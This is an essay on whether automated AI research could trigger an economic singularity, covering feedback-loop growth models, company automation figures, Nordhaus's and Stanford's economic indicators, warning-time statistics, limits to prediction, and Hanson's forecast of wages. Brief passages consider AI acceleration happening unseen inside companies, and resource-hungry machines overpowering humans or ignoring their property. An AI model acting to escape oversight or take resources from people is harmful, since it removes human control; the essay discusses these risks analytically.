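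Generation times seem to have a minimum. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading system can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the loop by improving an existing system after its main training, but nobody knows how far that can go. Ord points out that the fastest loops change very little. An AI agent might rewrite its instructions and tools within seconds, but if the underlying model stays the same, the gains will probably soon run out.

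If the generation time reaches a floor, and each generation improves on the last by the same proportion, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Ord describes an intelligence explosion with this shape. Progress starts at the steady rate of human research, accelerates as AI takes over and shortens the loop, continues at a steady machine rate, and finally levels off at some limit. The first three stages look like one of Hanson's transitions between growth modes. The equations give some support to the idea of more than one singularity, since the loop could move AI progress from one steady rate to another without approaching infinity. The equations don't determine the new rate, which depends on how short a generation can become.

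Ord also warns that an intelligence explosion could stop long before AI reached the limits of intelligence itself, because of the type of chip, the type of algorithm or a lack of training data. Some measures can also become infinite without anything remarkable happening. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes on a fixed set of tasks becomes infinite when its success rate reaches 100 per cent. METR's time horizon is somewhat similar, so even an infinite horizon would show only that AI had mastered the kind of tasks in the test.

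### From better AI to a faster economy

Better AI is not in itself a transition. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI that is better than people in general might not speed up technology much. New technologies need experiments, special materials and often official approval, and software can't speed up any of these very much.

A transition could also happen without an intelligence explosion. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that each year better hardware cuts the price of computation by about a third, and better software cuts the computation needed for a given task by about two-thirds. Together, these cut the cost of a given piece of AI work by at least three-quarters a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years. So even if the best AI stopped improving, mental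 work that only a few companies can now afford to automate would become cheap for almost everyone. The study compares this to the mechanisation of physical work and calls it "cognitive industrialization".

They treat self-improvement as one of four routes to AI more capable than large organisations of people. The others are larger systems, new kinds of AI, and large groups of AI agents working together. They expect frictions to turn any hyperbolic growth into an S-curve, though they do not know when. If AI progress keeps accelerating, they think it may bring a series of transformative changes across society rather than one sudden step. But they do not estimate economic growth during these changes, so the changes might be stages of a single transition in Hanson's sense. In their view, r affects how abruptly AI transforms the economy more than whether it does.

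### How much AI research is already automated?

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, and give the figure for March as 1 per cent. That is a striking rise in five months, but Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. The share of work led by AI can also rise a great deal without AI improving any faster, for example if Anthropic automates the easiest tasks first or if the remaining human tasks delay the rest.

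The number of tasks that AI completes is also a poor guide to the value of its work. In a note on Anthropic's productivity, METR (2026) considers the possibility that AI makes people more than 20 times as fast at writing code that nobody would have bothered to write before. If that code is worth 5 to 20 per cent as much as ordinary code, 20 lines of it are worth only as much as one to four ordinary lines. Anthropic put the overall speed-up of its research and development at "well short of" twofold.

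Researchers disagree widely about how much faster people would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. METR's note gives a guess of about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests about 5 times, and reports that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8. It criticises Anthropic for a much higher estimate of around 40. Some of these figures define the speed-up differently, but most of the gap between 3.5 and 40 comes from different assumptions about bottlenecks. Ho and Whitfill's weight of one-third on labour would give 8, assuming no duplication.

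OpenAI has released a different measure, which shows that by mid-August its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. Li and colleagues note that this is neither research effort as the equation defines it nor an estimate of r, and that OpenAI's compute was growing at the same time. To estimate r properly, Chan and colleagues would need to know how companies divide their spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* partly addresses this by covering how the company allocates its compute, as well as how much research AI does and how well people oversee it.

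Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 16 of the interviews, researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth, and in 11 they mentioned limits on compute. These results are compatible, because people can worry about an event they don't expect. Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

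People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail. But the companies have investors to impress and attract people who already believe in rapid progress, while academics told Field and colleagues that such ideas could damage their reputation. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder to automate. This matters for the feedback loop because a measure based mostly on code could rise towards 100 per cent while people still chose every experiment.

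The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, largely those who had written on the subject, taken part in related workshops or were personal contacts, so the result of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to all AI researchers. The interviews also took place months before most of the automation that Anthropic has since reported.

Outside checks on automated AI research are only beginning. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic gave METR access to confidential evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted material could help other developers move faster. Even with access to that material,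 METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

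## Could we tell when a transition is coming?

If better AI starts to speed up the whole economy, the change will eventually show up in national statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus worked out which figures should change and checked them for the United States. He counted growth above 20 per cent a year as a singularity. At that rate, an economy doubles in just under four years.

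### Signs in the economic figures

Nordhaus's argument depends on how readily businesses replace labour with computers and software, which he calls information capital. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If the price of computing halves relative to wages and the elasticity is 1.25, businesses use 2.4 times as much computing relative to labour, so their spending on it rises by 19 per cent relative to their wage bill. If the elasticity is 0.8, they use only 1.7 times as much, and their relative spending falls by 13 per cent.

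If the elasticity is above 1, the fastest-improving part of the economy takes a growing share of spending, and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, that share shrinks towards zero, and even extraordinary computers eventually make little difference to growth.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth explodes after about 70 years. Wages explode too, although the workers' share of income falls towards zero. Growth passes 20 per cent a year when about 80 per cent of income goes to the owners of capital.

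He looked for six signs that the American economy was on such a path. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) uses three of them in a tracker that the lab updates every month.

| Sign | What it should do before a singularity | Result in 2017 | Reading in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Be above 1 | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
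| Productivity growth | Rise | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income | Rise towards 100% | Positive | Strong |
| Capital relative to output | Rise faster and faster | Negative | Not tracked |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rise towards 100% | Positive | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Productivity growth that statistics miss | Show up in industries that use computers | Negative | Not tracked |

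The two positive results were weak. Capital's share of income had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80 per cent in 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80 per cent of all capital. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. But his dates depend on capital continuing to replace labour at its recent pace, and a singularity would change that pace.

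Economists disagree about whether at least one sign should rise or fall. Nordhaus expected capital to rise relative to output. The Stanford lab dropped this test because each machine would eventually produce more and more, which would make the ratio fall. Nordhaus's equations support the lab unless one counts better machines as more capital, as he does.

The lab added other signs, including energy use and interest rates. Interest rates could rise early, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, and borrowers must then offer them more. In May 2026, three of the tracker's 12 indicators gave mild evidence of a transformation and seven gave none, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). By July, two gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence in either month.

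"Strong evidence" is weaker here than it sounds, because an indicator can count as strong simply because it has kept rising since before 2010. The lab fits a trend to each indicator up to 2019, then calculates how unusual the latest figures would be if the indicator had stayed near its 2010 level. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, have long been rising. One of the mild ones, the share of computing equipment in all business equipment, has only returned to its level of the early 2000s. Even if nothing had changed since 2010, each indicator would have a one in five chance of counting as mild or strong.

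National averages can also hide a change in one part of the economy. Fortune (2026) quoted Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, who inferred a large contribution from AI because output in information and communications had risen while employment there fell. Stanford Digital Economy Lab found in the payroll records of 25,000 American firms that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had shrunk by 3.8 per cent a year since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but had grown by 2 per cent a year in the least exposed. Employment across all ages grew even in the most exposed occupations. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work. But if AI is responsible, some of its social effects have arrived well before any break in productivity.

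Nordhaus expected a long warning. He wrote that the economic displacement of workers "will flash warning signals", which would give people time to decide how to organise the resulting society. That expectation is reasonable for the transition he simulated, which takes decades, but much less safe for one as fast as Hanson projected, which would take only a few years. The Stanford tracker averages each indicator over a year, so six months after a sudden change, half of the data in each average would still predate it.

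### Why the date stays uncertain

Someone monitoring AI research itself might get an earlier warning. In October 2026, Li and colleagues calculated how much warning the feedback loop in AI research would give. They used Chan and colleagues' growth equation and central estimates, but assumed that improvements arrive at random times.

Suppose that each improvement doubles software quality, and that the average wait for the next one is 4.5 months. Each later wait is on average 76 per cent as long as the one before, so the mean time until the finite-time singularity is 19 months. The actual waits can be much longer or shorter than average, so the 5 to 95 per cent range for the total runs from about 10 to 32 months. There is a 14 per cent chance that the singularity comes within a year.

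Much of this spread comes from the first few waits. The first wait alone accounts for 42 per cent of the variance, because later waits are so short that even an unusually long one adds little.

One might expect the forecast to become more precise as the event approaches. It does in months, but not in proportion to the time left. After each doubling, the process is the same as it was at the start, except that everything happens faster by the same factor. The mean time left and the range around it shrink together:

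| Current average doubling time | Mean time left | 5 to 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 19 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| 2 months | 8.4 months | 4.3 to 14.2 months |
| 1 month | 4.2 months | 2.1 to 7.1 months |
| 1 week | 4.2 weeks | 2.1 to 7.1 weeks |

The top of the range is always 3.3 times the bottom, and waiting does not narrow it. In this model, an improvement that is three months overdue is no more likely to arrive tomorrow than it was on any earlier day. Until it arrives, the mean time left stays at 19 months, so the forecast date moves a day later every day.

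The range depends heavily on the size of each improvement. If each one raises quality by 1 per cent, hundreds of small delays and early arrivals largely cancel out, and the range is 15.5 to 17.9 months. If each one raises quality tenfold, the range is 7 to 57 months. Li and colleagues treat the size as a free parameter because no existing measure corresponds directly to it.

### When a response would have to start

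Any policy that takes time to prepare needs a starting date, and the model gives a rule for choosing one. With improvements that double quality, there is a 95 per cent chance that the time left is at least 2.15 times the current average doubling time. A response that takes a year, and must be ready in time with 95 per cent probability, therefore has to start while

doubling time ≥ 12 / 2.15 ≈ 5.6 months

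At that point the mean time left is almost two years. Someone who waited until the mean fell to one year would have less than an even chance of being ready.

In the example, the doubling time for software quality is already down to 4.5 months. A year-long response that started then would be ready in time in 86 per cent of cases, short of the 95 per cent standard. In the real world the countdown has not begun, because AI has not yet taken over all AI research. If software quality is still doubling every 4.5 months when it does, a year-long response would have to start before full automation to have a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time.

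The rule uses the current doubling time instead of a calendar date, which is sensible when the date is so uncertain. But the current average doubling time is hard to estimate from a few irregular improvements. The rule also measures the time left until quality becomes infinite. Dangerous or disruptive abilities would come earlier, and if each generation takes some minimum time, quality never becomes infinite. A real plan would therefore need a deadline based on a specific ability.

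### How many improvements reveal an acceleration

Li and colleagues also asked how soon an observer could tell the accelerating process from steady exponential growth. To make the task as easy as they could, they assumed that the observer knows the starting rate, knows exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next if growth were accelerating, and sees every improvement as it arrives. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer decides once which process is under way, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error whichever it is.

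This is still difficult, because random waits are so uneven. If growth were steady, with an average wait of 4.5 months, about one wait in ten would be shorter than two weeks. A single quick improvement is therefore weak evidence of acceleration. The earliest waits are hardly any evidence at all, since the two processes have not yet had time to diverge. The evidence builds up roughly with the cube of the number of improvements, which leads to an approximate formula for the number needed:

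n ≈ 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

Here ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio between one average wait and the next. For doublings, ℓ is 0.27 and the formula gives 7.6, or eight doublings in practice.

The formula is exact only in the limit of very small improvements, so it needs checking for steps as large as doublings. The paper's bounds, which hold for improvements of any size, put the number of doublings needed between 6 and 16. An exact calculation gives nine, because the error is 6.4 per cent after eight doublings and 3.3 per cent after nine. The ninth doubling makes software 512 times as good as at the start and arrives, on average, after 17.3 of the 19 months. That leaves a mean of 1.7 months, with a range of 0.9 to 2.8.

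Small improvements give far more warning:

| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Average time until the decision | Mean time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10 per cent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

An observer needs 130 improvements of 1 per cent to prove statistically that progress is accelerating, but together they raise quality less than fourfold. So if progress comes in many small steps that someone can count, there is time to act. If it comes in a few large steps, by the time the observer has that proof, it is too late for a response that takes a year. Anyone who needs a year to respond would have to act on weaker evidence and accept more false alarms.

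### What a real observer would not know

Real observers have much less information than this. Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that observers who do not know the starting rate need about 1.6 times as many improvements. For doublings, that means about 14 instead of nine, which would leave roughly two weeks. If observers do not know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because a sufficiently slight acceleration looks just like steady growth. The calculation also assumes that acceleration begins with the first observation and that the observer tests for it only once. Repeating the test after every improvement will raise more false alarms.

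It is unclear what to count. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model, and a day later it withdrew three because of a sign error. Many of the manuscripts concern related results, so an observer would have to decide how many separate discoveries they contain. For AI research, the observer would also have to decide which discoveries made later systems better.

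Uncertainty about the returns ratio changes the forecast more than random timing does. Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to one published 90 per cent interval for the ratio, 0.73 to 2.09. This gives a 26 per cent chance that the ratio is at or below 1, in which case no finite-time singularity occurs. If the ratio is above 1, the median wait is about 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance of more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. The mean wait is infinite, because a ratio barely above 1 puts the singularity extremely far in the future.

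Li and colleagues say that none of these figures is a forecast of AI development. The model leaves out shortages of compute and data, setbacks, and changes in the returns to research. Roodman's median year of 2047 is not a prediction either. The conclusions about warning time are more reliable than the dates, because they concern an observer who knows more than any real one could. But a real observer can also use evidence from outside the model, such as how a company uses its researchers and chips, and may notice an acceleration sooner.

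Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose a more direct test in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. They want companies to use records of computing power, energy use and test scores to estimate p, the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. This is the exponent φ in Sandberg's equation. If p stays above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date.

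But p depends on how one measures capability. If a score doubles every year, p is 1. The logarithm of the same score rises by equal steps, so its p is 0, although the AI systems are the same. Jafari and colleagues choose one standard scale, based on how far a system's errors have fallen, and state that p would stay the same under any rescaling of the errors that keeps their order, which cannot be right in general. The test is therefore most useful for quantities with natural units, such as the compute needed to train an equally good system. Even for these, a p above 1 this year does not show that p will stay above 1.

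### Evidence that both sides can explain

Better data might not settle the argument over how fast and how far AI will progress. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that CSET held in July 2025 with researchers from AI companies, universities, government and civil society. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability or slower progress that levels off earlier. Both groups' assumptions let them explain contrary evidence as temporary.

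For example, AI systems at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could reply that the models only lacked good software and would soon catch up. Successes can also be interpreted both ways. When AI automates a growing share of research tasks, people who expect fast progress think this will speed up the automation of the rest. Those who expect slow progress think AI is finishing the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and will then get stuck.

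Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which automation could proceed:

- AI takes over more and more research, and each gain speeds up the next.
- AI takes over more and more research, but the gains are too small to keep progress accelerating.
- Some tasks resist automation and hold back everything else.
- People keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so they remain central even if progress is fast.

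We would expect the share of work that is automated to rise early in all four, so the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads is poor evidence for choosing among them. We would learn more from knowing whether the compute needed for a given result is falling faster than before, and whether researchers are moving into kinds of work that did not previously exist.

The workshop's participants still wanted more data. One proposal is to track AI's progress through four steps of research work: engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and setting the direction of research. The time between the earlier steps might help to predict when AI will reach the last one. But Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the last two steps, and they warn that evidence of progress on them may appear only shortly before full automation.

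Evidence from inside companies, by contrast, reflects real work, but it usually arrives late, and companies may not want to share it. Changes in hiring could be especially slow to appear, since AI might sideline researchers before a company changes whom it employs. A growing gap between the models a company uses internally and those it releases would be another sign, though outsiders can measure it only if the company tells them.

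How soon the public notices also depends on how easily skill at AI research carries over to other work. If AI needs new data or slow physical experiments in each field, large effects on the economy will lag behind automated research, and governments could use that time to respond. If it needs neither, Toner and colleagues think an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company that built them. In that case, Nordhaus's indicators could all look normal until very late.

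## Are there limits in principle to predicting what follows?

Someone who knew exactly when the next transition would begin might still have no idea how people would live after it. Poor data partly explain this, but some writers argue that no data would be good enough to predict it. They give four reasons: we may be unable to understand minds greater than ours, nobody can know a discovery before someone makes it, tiny causes can have enormous effects, and people who hear a forecast may change what they do. Hanson has nevertheless published a detailed forecast of work and wages after the next transition, which is a good test of how much can be predicted despite these limits.

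### Minds greater than ours

Vinge planned a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and once submitted a similar one to the editor John Campbell. Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In an account quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, Vinge concluded that extrapolation breaks down when writers try to imagine intelligences greater than their own. By 1993, he thought that science-fiction writers in general were running into "an opaque wall across the future". This supposed limit is called the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole from which no light can escape.

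The idea is partly right. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could play just as well by making those moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* therefore points out that people who write a program that plays better than they do cannot predict its exact moves.

Deep Blue's programmers could still predict that it would usually win. Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to set up, explains the difference with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose a human player gives a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. If there are 20 legal moves and the player has no idea which is best, each might get 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using these probabilities. On any one turn the player expects the same moves from both programs, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against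 RandomBlue. An unexpected move is probably a good one that the player overlooked if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

This reply to Vinge works best when there is one strong player with a known aim. If two copies of Deep Blue play each other, an observer can expect excellent chess but can't say which copy will win. A society with many powerful AI systems with different aims would be more like that match.

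*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) suggests that some outcomes might be predictable even then. Whatever goals the first systems have, those that try to acquire more computing power will tend to get more of it and spread. In time they will make up most of the population and use all the available computing power. The argument assumes only variation, copying and limited resources, so a forecaster can follow it without understanding what the systems think about. It would fail if one system or a strong world government controlled everything, and Hutter considers both possibilities.

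He still expects the details to become incomprehensible. Efficient systems would compress their data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise to anyone who can't decode them. He thinks outsiders could eventually monitor only coarse statistical or physical properties, such as how much energy the new society used, and might have no idea what the energy was for.

Vinge has defended both a strong and a weak version of the event horizon. Hanson complained in 1998 that the word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking about what comes after a singularity. In his reply, Vinge restated the claim more mildly, saying that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that human-level minds can understand higher ones in a general way, if slowly. But in a 2008 interview with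 Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he still leaned towards the strong version, and said that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because people, unlike goldfish, have language and abstract ideas and could ask the new minds to explain themselves.

How much people could understand also depends on what the new minds are like. Vinge distinguished minds that are only faster than ours from minds that are better. A human mind running a million times faster would fit more than eleven days of thought into every second. People couldn't keep up with it, but they would know roughly what it wanted and how it reasoned. A better mind could be much stranger. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of thinking.

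### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general argument, which does not require superhuman minds. It appears in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, his attack on theories that claim to predict the stages of history. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* outlines it in three steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
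2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore no such method can predict the future course of human history.

An article on Mises Wire calls the second step the key one. The argument for it resembles the point about Deep Blue's moves. A forecaster who could predict in detail what scientists will discover would already know it, so it would no longer be a future discovery.

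Popper's argument is a strong reason to doubt forecasts of what people will discover, but a much weaker reason to doubt forecasts of how fast they will progress. Farmer and Lafond could forecast the price of solar panels without knowing which improvements engineers would make, because they only had to assume that improvements would keep coming at about the same rate. Popper's argument still applies indirectly, since a discovery can change that rate. A growth forecast can therefore be reasonable as long as nobody discovers a new source of growth, but a singularity, as Hanson defines it, begins with such a discovery.

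Popper had a separate objection to extending trends. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, he argued that nobody can find or test a law by observing a single process. Watching one caterpillar, however carefully, will not help someone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. A biologist who has watched other caterpillars can predict it. Hanson hopes that farming and industry can serve as the other cases, but farming and industry belong to the same history as the event he wants to predict. A caterpillar sheds its skin several times before it changes form, and is larger each time. Someone who had seen only these changes would expect the next one to produce an even larger caterpillar.

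Some of the course of history can still be predicted, because knowledge influences some things much more than others and takes time to spread. Demographers can estimate how many people will be 40 in 2060, because those people have all been born already. Forecasters can also study the likely effects of inventions that exist but are not yet widely used.

This last method works only while there is a gap between invention and use, and that gap may be shrinking. Vinge wrote in 1993 that new ideas had once taken decades to enter the general culture but now seemed to take about eighteen months, though he acknowledged that he might just be losing his imagination with age. If AI systems made discoveries and put them to use within weeks, forecasters would have almost no time to study one discovery before the next arrived.

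### Small causes with large effects

In 1873, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote about "singular points", by which he meant situations where an influence too small to measure has a very large effect, not accelerating growth. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his examples, including a rock balanced on a mountainside, the spark that sets fire to a forest and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". On a watershed between two valleys, an imperceptible push determines which valley a traveller enters, and prediction becomes impossible.

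When errors in a forecast keep doubling, even much better measurements extend it only a little. Suppose the error doubles every month. Making the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate would keep the forecast useful for only about ten months longer, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how a crowd can have a singular point. Of a hundred people in a square, one will start a riot without encouragement, one will join if a single other person is rioting, one will join if two are, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the next joins, and soon all hundred are rioting. But if the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, nobody follows the first. The two crowds would look almost identical in a survey. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites models of this kind to help explain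 why revolutions and wars often surprise even the people who take part in them.

But not every situation is a singular point. A rock at the bottom of a valley stays there if someone pushes it. Even at a singular point, some things are predictable, as a traveller on a watershed knows that both routes lead downhill. Jedlička's example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails, has a predictable part and an unpredictable part. Someone in 1840 could have seen that people had to move goods from one train to another wherever two gauges met, and so could have expected strong pressure for a common standard. Which gauge would win was unpredictable because it depended on politics and a war. An Act of Parliament settled Britain's "gauge war" in 1846, and in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge to replace more than twenty others.

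Transpolitica gives a more extreme example, in which the decay of a radioactive atom sets off a nuclear bomb. The explosion will predictably devastate the area, even though nobody can predict when it will happen. This shows that an unpredictable cause can have predictable effects. The example is less helpful for predicting the effects of a transition caused by AI, because physicists have studied nuclear explosions, while nobody has seen an economy in which machines do most of the thinking.

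### Forecasts that change behaviour

People, unlike falling rocks, react to predictions about themselves. Jedlička uses the standard example of a bank run. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it had been sound.

Fisher and Severini think belief in an inevitable singularity could work in a similar way. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". The weak version of this view is that a transformation is likely, and the strong version is that it is certain. Vinge held the strong version, writing in 1993 that if the singularity can happen, it will, because anyone who banned the research would only ensure that someone else succeeded first. Companies and governments that believe this have a powerful reason to reach it before their rivals. Fisher and Severini conclude that if human-level AI becomes inevitable,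 it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

The belief probably does speed up investment, but it is less self-fulfilling than a bank run. A run can ruin any bank if enough customers join it, but confidence can't produce a machine that is technically impossible. A company may also join the race just because it sees a fair chance of large profits, so persuading its managers that success isn't inevitable might not slow them down much.

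Jedlička is more interested in forecasts that may fail because people react to them. He criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose control of society to AI and hardly resist. He argues that disruptive technology has repeatedly led to organised resistance, such as the machine-breaking by English textile workers in 1811 and 1812 and by farm workers in the early 1830s. He therefore distinguishes the technological singularity from what he calls a social singularity, a break in social life caused by people expecting the technological one. The social singularity can happen first and may prevent the technological one.

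Jedlička counts a response to AI as a social singularity only if it is strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest alone does not qualify. This makes a social singularity hard to identify, because an observer would have to know what would have happened without it. It is also hard to predict. Jedlička thinks an upheaval might stop AI, fail to stop it, or strengthen the people already in power if they suppressed it. His argument is a good reason to distrust any forecast that leaves out opposition, but it does little to help predict what that opposition would achieve.

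The recent growth of local opposition to data centres in the United States shows how difficult the definition is to apply. People can organise against something AI companies need well before economic growth changes. Forecasts based only on chips and algorithms can also go wrong, since a town that refuses a data centre affects where, and perhaps how fast, companies can add computing power.

This opposition does not show that a social singularity has begun. Opponents complain about utility bills, water use and air pollution, as they might about a large factory, and none of these complaints requires any belief about superhuman machines. Companies may also build elsewhere. Local campaigns are a poor guide to national opinion because people organise them where feeling is strongest. The hunger strikes against advanced AI that Jedlička mentions are closer to his idea in motive, but they have had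 far less effect.

Forecasters can sometimes allow for the reaction to their own forecast. Suppose that companies would build 90 data centres if nobody published a forecast, and that opponents would stop one for every two forecast. A forecast of 90 would be wrong, because companies would build only 45, but a forecast of 60 would come true, because opponents would stop 30 of the 90. To find that number, the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react, and nobody knows that in a new situation. There may also be no forecast that would come true once published. If people ignored any forecast of up to 50 but stopped all except ten data centres when they heard a higher one, companies would build 90 after a forecast of 50 or less and ten after any higher forecast.

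### Hanson's forecast of work and wages

In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson uses ordinary economics to predict what would happen to workers if machines could do most mental tasks as well as people. He compares the economy to a landscape of tasks. The tasks at which people have the greatest advantage over machines, such as gourmet cooking, are on high ground. The tasks that machines do better are under the sea, and people and machines are equally good at those along the shore. The water rises as machines get cheaper or cleverer.

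Automation lowers wages for the tasks machines take over, because demand for human work on them falls. But most tasks in an economy depend on one another, so when machines do one task better, the remaining human tasks become more valuable. In the 1920s, mass-produced cars lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands and raised the pay of machinists and car designers. Hanson thinks the gains have usually been larger than the losses so far.

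A simple example shows why this could go on for a long time and then suddenly stop. Suppose that every unit of a product requires ten tasks, each of which takes a worker one hour. Machines take over the tasks one by one and cost almost nothing to run. Workers can switch between tasks, and competition keeps the price of the product equal to its cost. The wage, measured by how much of the product an hour's pay can buy, then changes as follows:

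| Tasks done by machines | Hours of human work per unit | Hourly wage (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | the cost of a machine for an hour |

In Hanson's example, wages rise tenfold while there is still something that only people can do. Once machines can do the last such task, no employer will pay a worker more than a machine costs, and wages fall almost to zero. Real workers can't change jobs as easily as those in the example, and many would lose out much earlier. But the example shows that high average wages are no evidence that a collapse is far off. Vinge suggested watching for lasting technological unemployment as a sign that the singularity was approaching. On Hanson's account, that sign might not appear in the average figures until very late.

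How suddenly wages fall depends on how much tasks differ in difficulty for machines. Hanson expects many tasks to be about equally difficult, so that a small improvement in machines would let them take over all of these tasks. Some jobs might remain for humans, because rich people may still want human beings to serve and entertain them, and wages for such work could rise. If machines take over every job, he expects wages too low for most people to live on.

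Owners do well in either case, because the income that used to go to workers has to go to someone else. About two-thirds of income in rich countries is paid directly as wages. Machine workers would not keep this income for long. People could copy them so cheaply that their numbers would grow faster than the economy, and their pay would fall to the cost of running them. The rest would go to the owners of land and of businesses that build, supply or maintain machines. Hanson expects these owners' wealth to grow about as fast as the economy. People who started with nothing would not share in this growth. If the economy doubled every three months, an investment of $1,000 that kept pace with it would be worth $256,000 after two years.

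This result depends on several assumptions. The plateau comes from Hanson's 2008 guess that copying human brains into computers offered the best chance of human-level machines within a century. Copies of people would be about as good as people at most tasks, so they would flood most of the landscape at once. Developers have instead built today's AI systems by training them on data, and METR's latest tests showed that these systems' abilities are much more uneven. Uneven machines might flood the landscape gradually, which would give wages longer to rise and people longer to adapt. The collapse at the end would remain, however, because it depends only on machines eventually doing every important task more cheaply than people.

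Copying brains also makes the forecast easier because Hanson's machines fall in love, gossip and commit crimes as people do. They are the faster human minds that Vinge thought comparatively easy to imagine. If the new minds wanted quite different things, the argument about wages would still apply, but Hanson's picture of how they live would not.

The most important assumption for human beings is that they will keep their property. Hanson thinks that a small part of the new wealth would let people live comfortably, and that machines closely involved in the economy would be unlikely to attack them. He points out that tall and short people trade with and marry one another and do not go to war. However, tall and short people are about equally powerful, and Hanson's machines and their human owners might not be. Hutter also starts from competition for resources but is much more pessimistic. If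 machines keep converting more matter into computers, human beings become weaker competitors for the same resources, and their only option may be to flee. Economic theory can't settle this disagreement, because economists usually assume that someone enforces property rights.

Hanson considers whether politics could prevent all this. He thinks cheap robots would be so profitable that a ban would create a huge black market unless governments enforced it harshly worldwide. His argument is more convincing for small robots than for large data centres, which would be hard to hide. Governments could also change who benefits by taxing the machines' owners instead of banning the machines.

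### Constraints, directions and events

Hanson's article contains claims of very different strength. Each row of this table needs more assumptions than the one above it:

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Where a machine does a job as well as a person, the wage can't stay far above the machine's cost | Employers are free to choose and care mainly about cost |
| A growing share of all income goes to owners | Machines also replace people in most tasks |
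| People can live comfortably on what they own | Most people also own something or receive a share, and the machines respect this |
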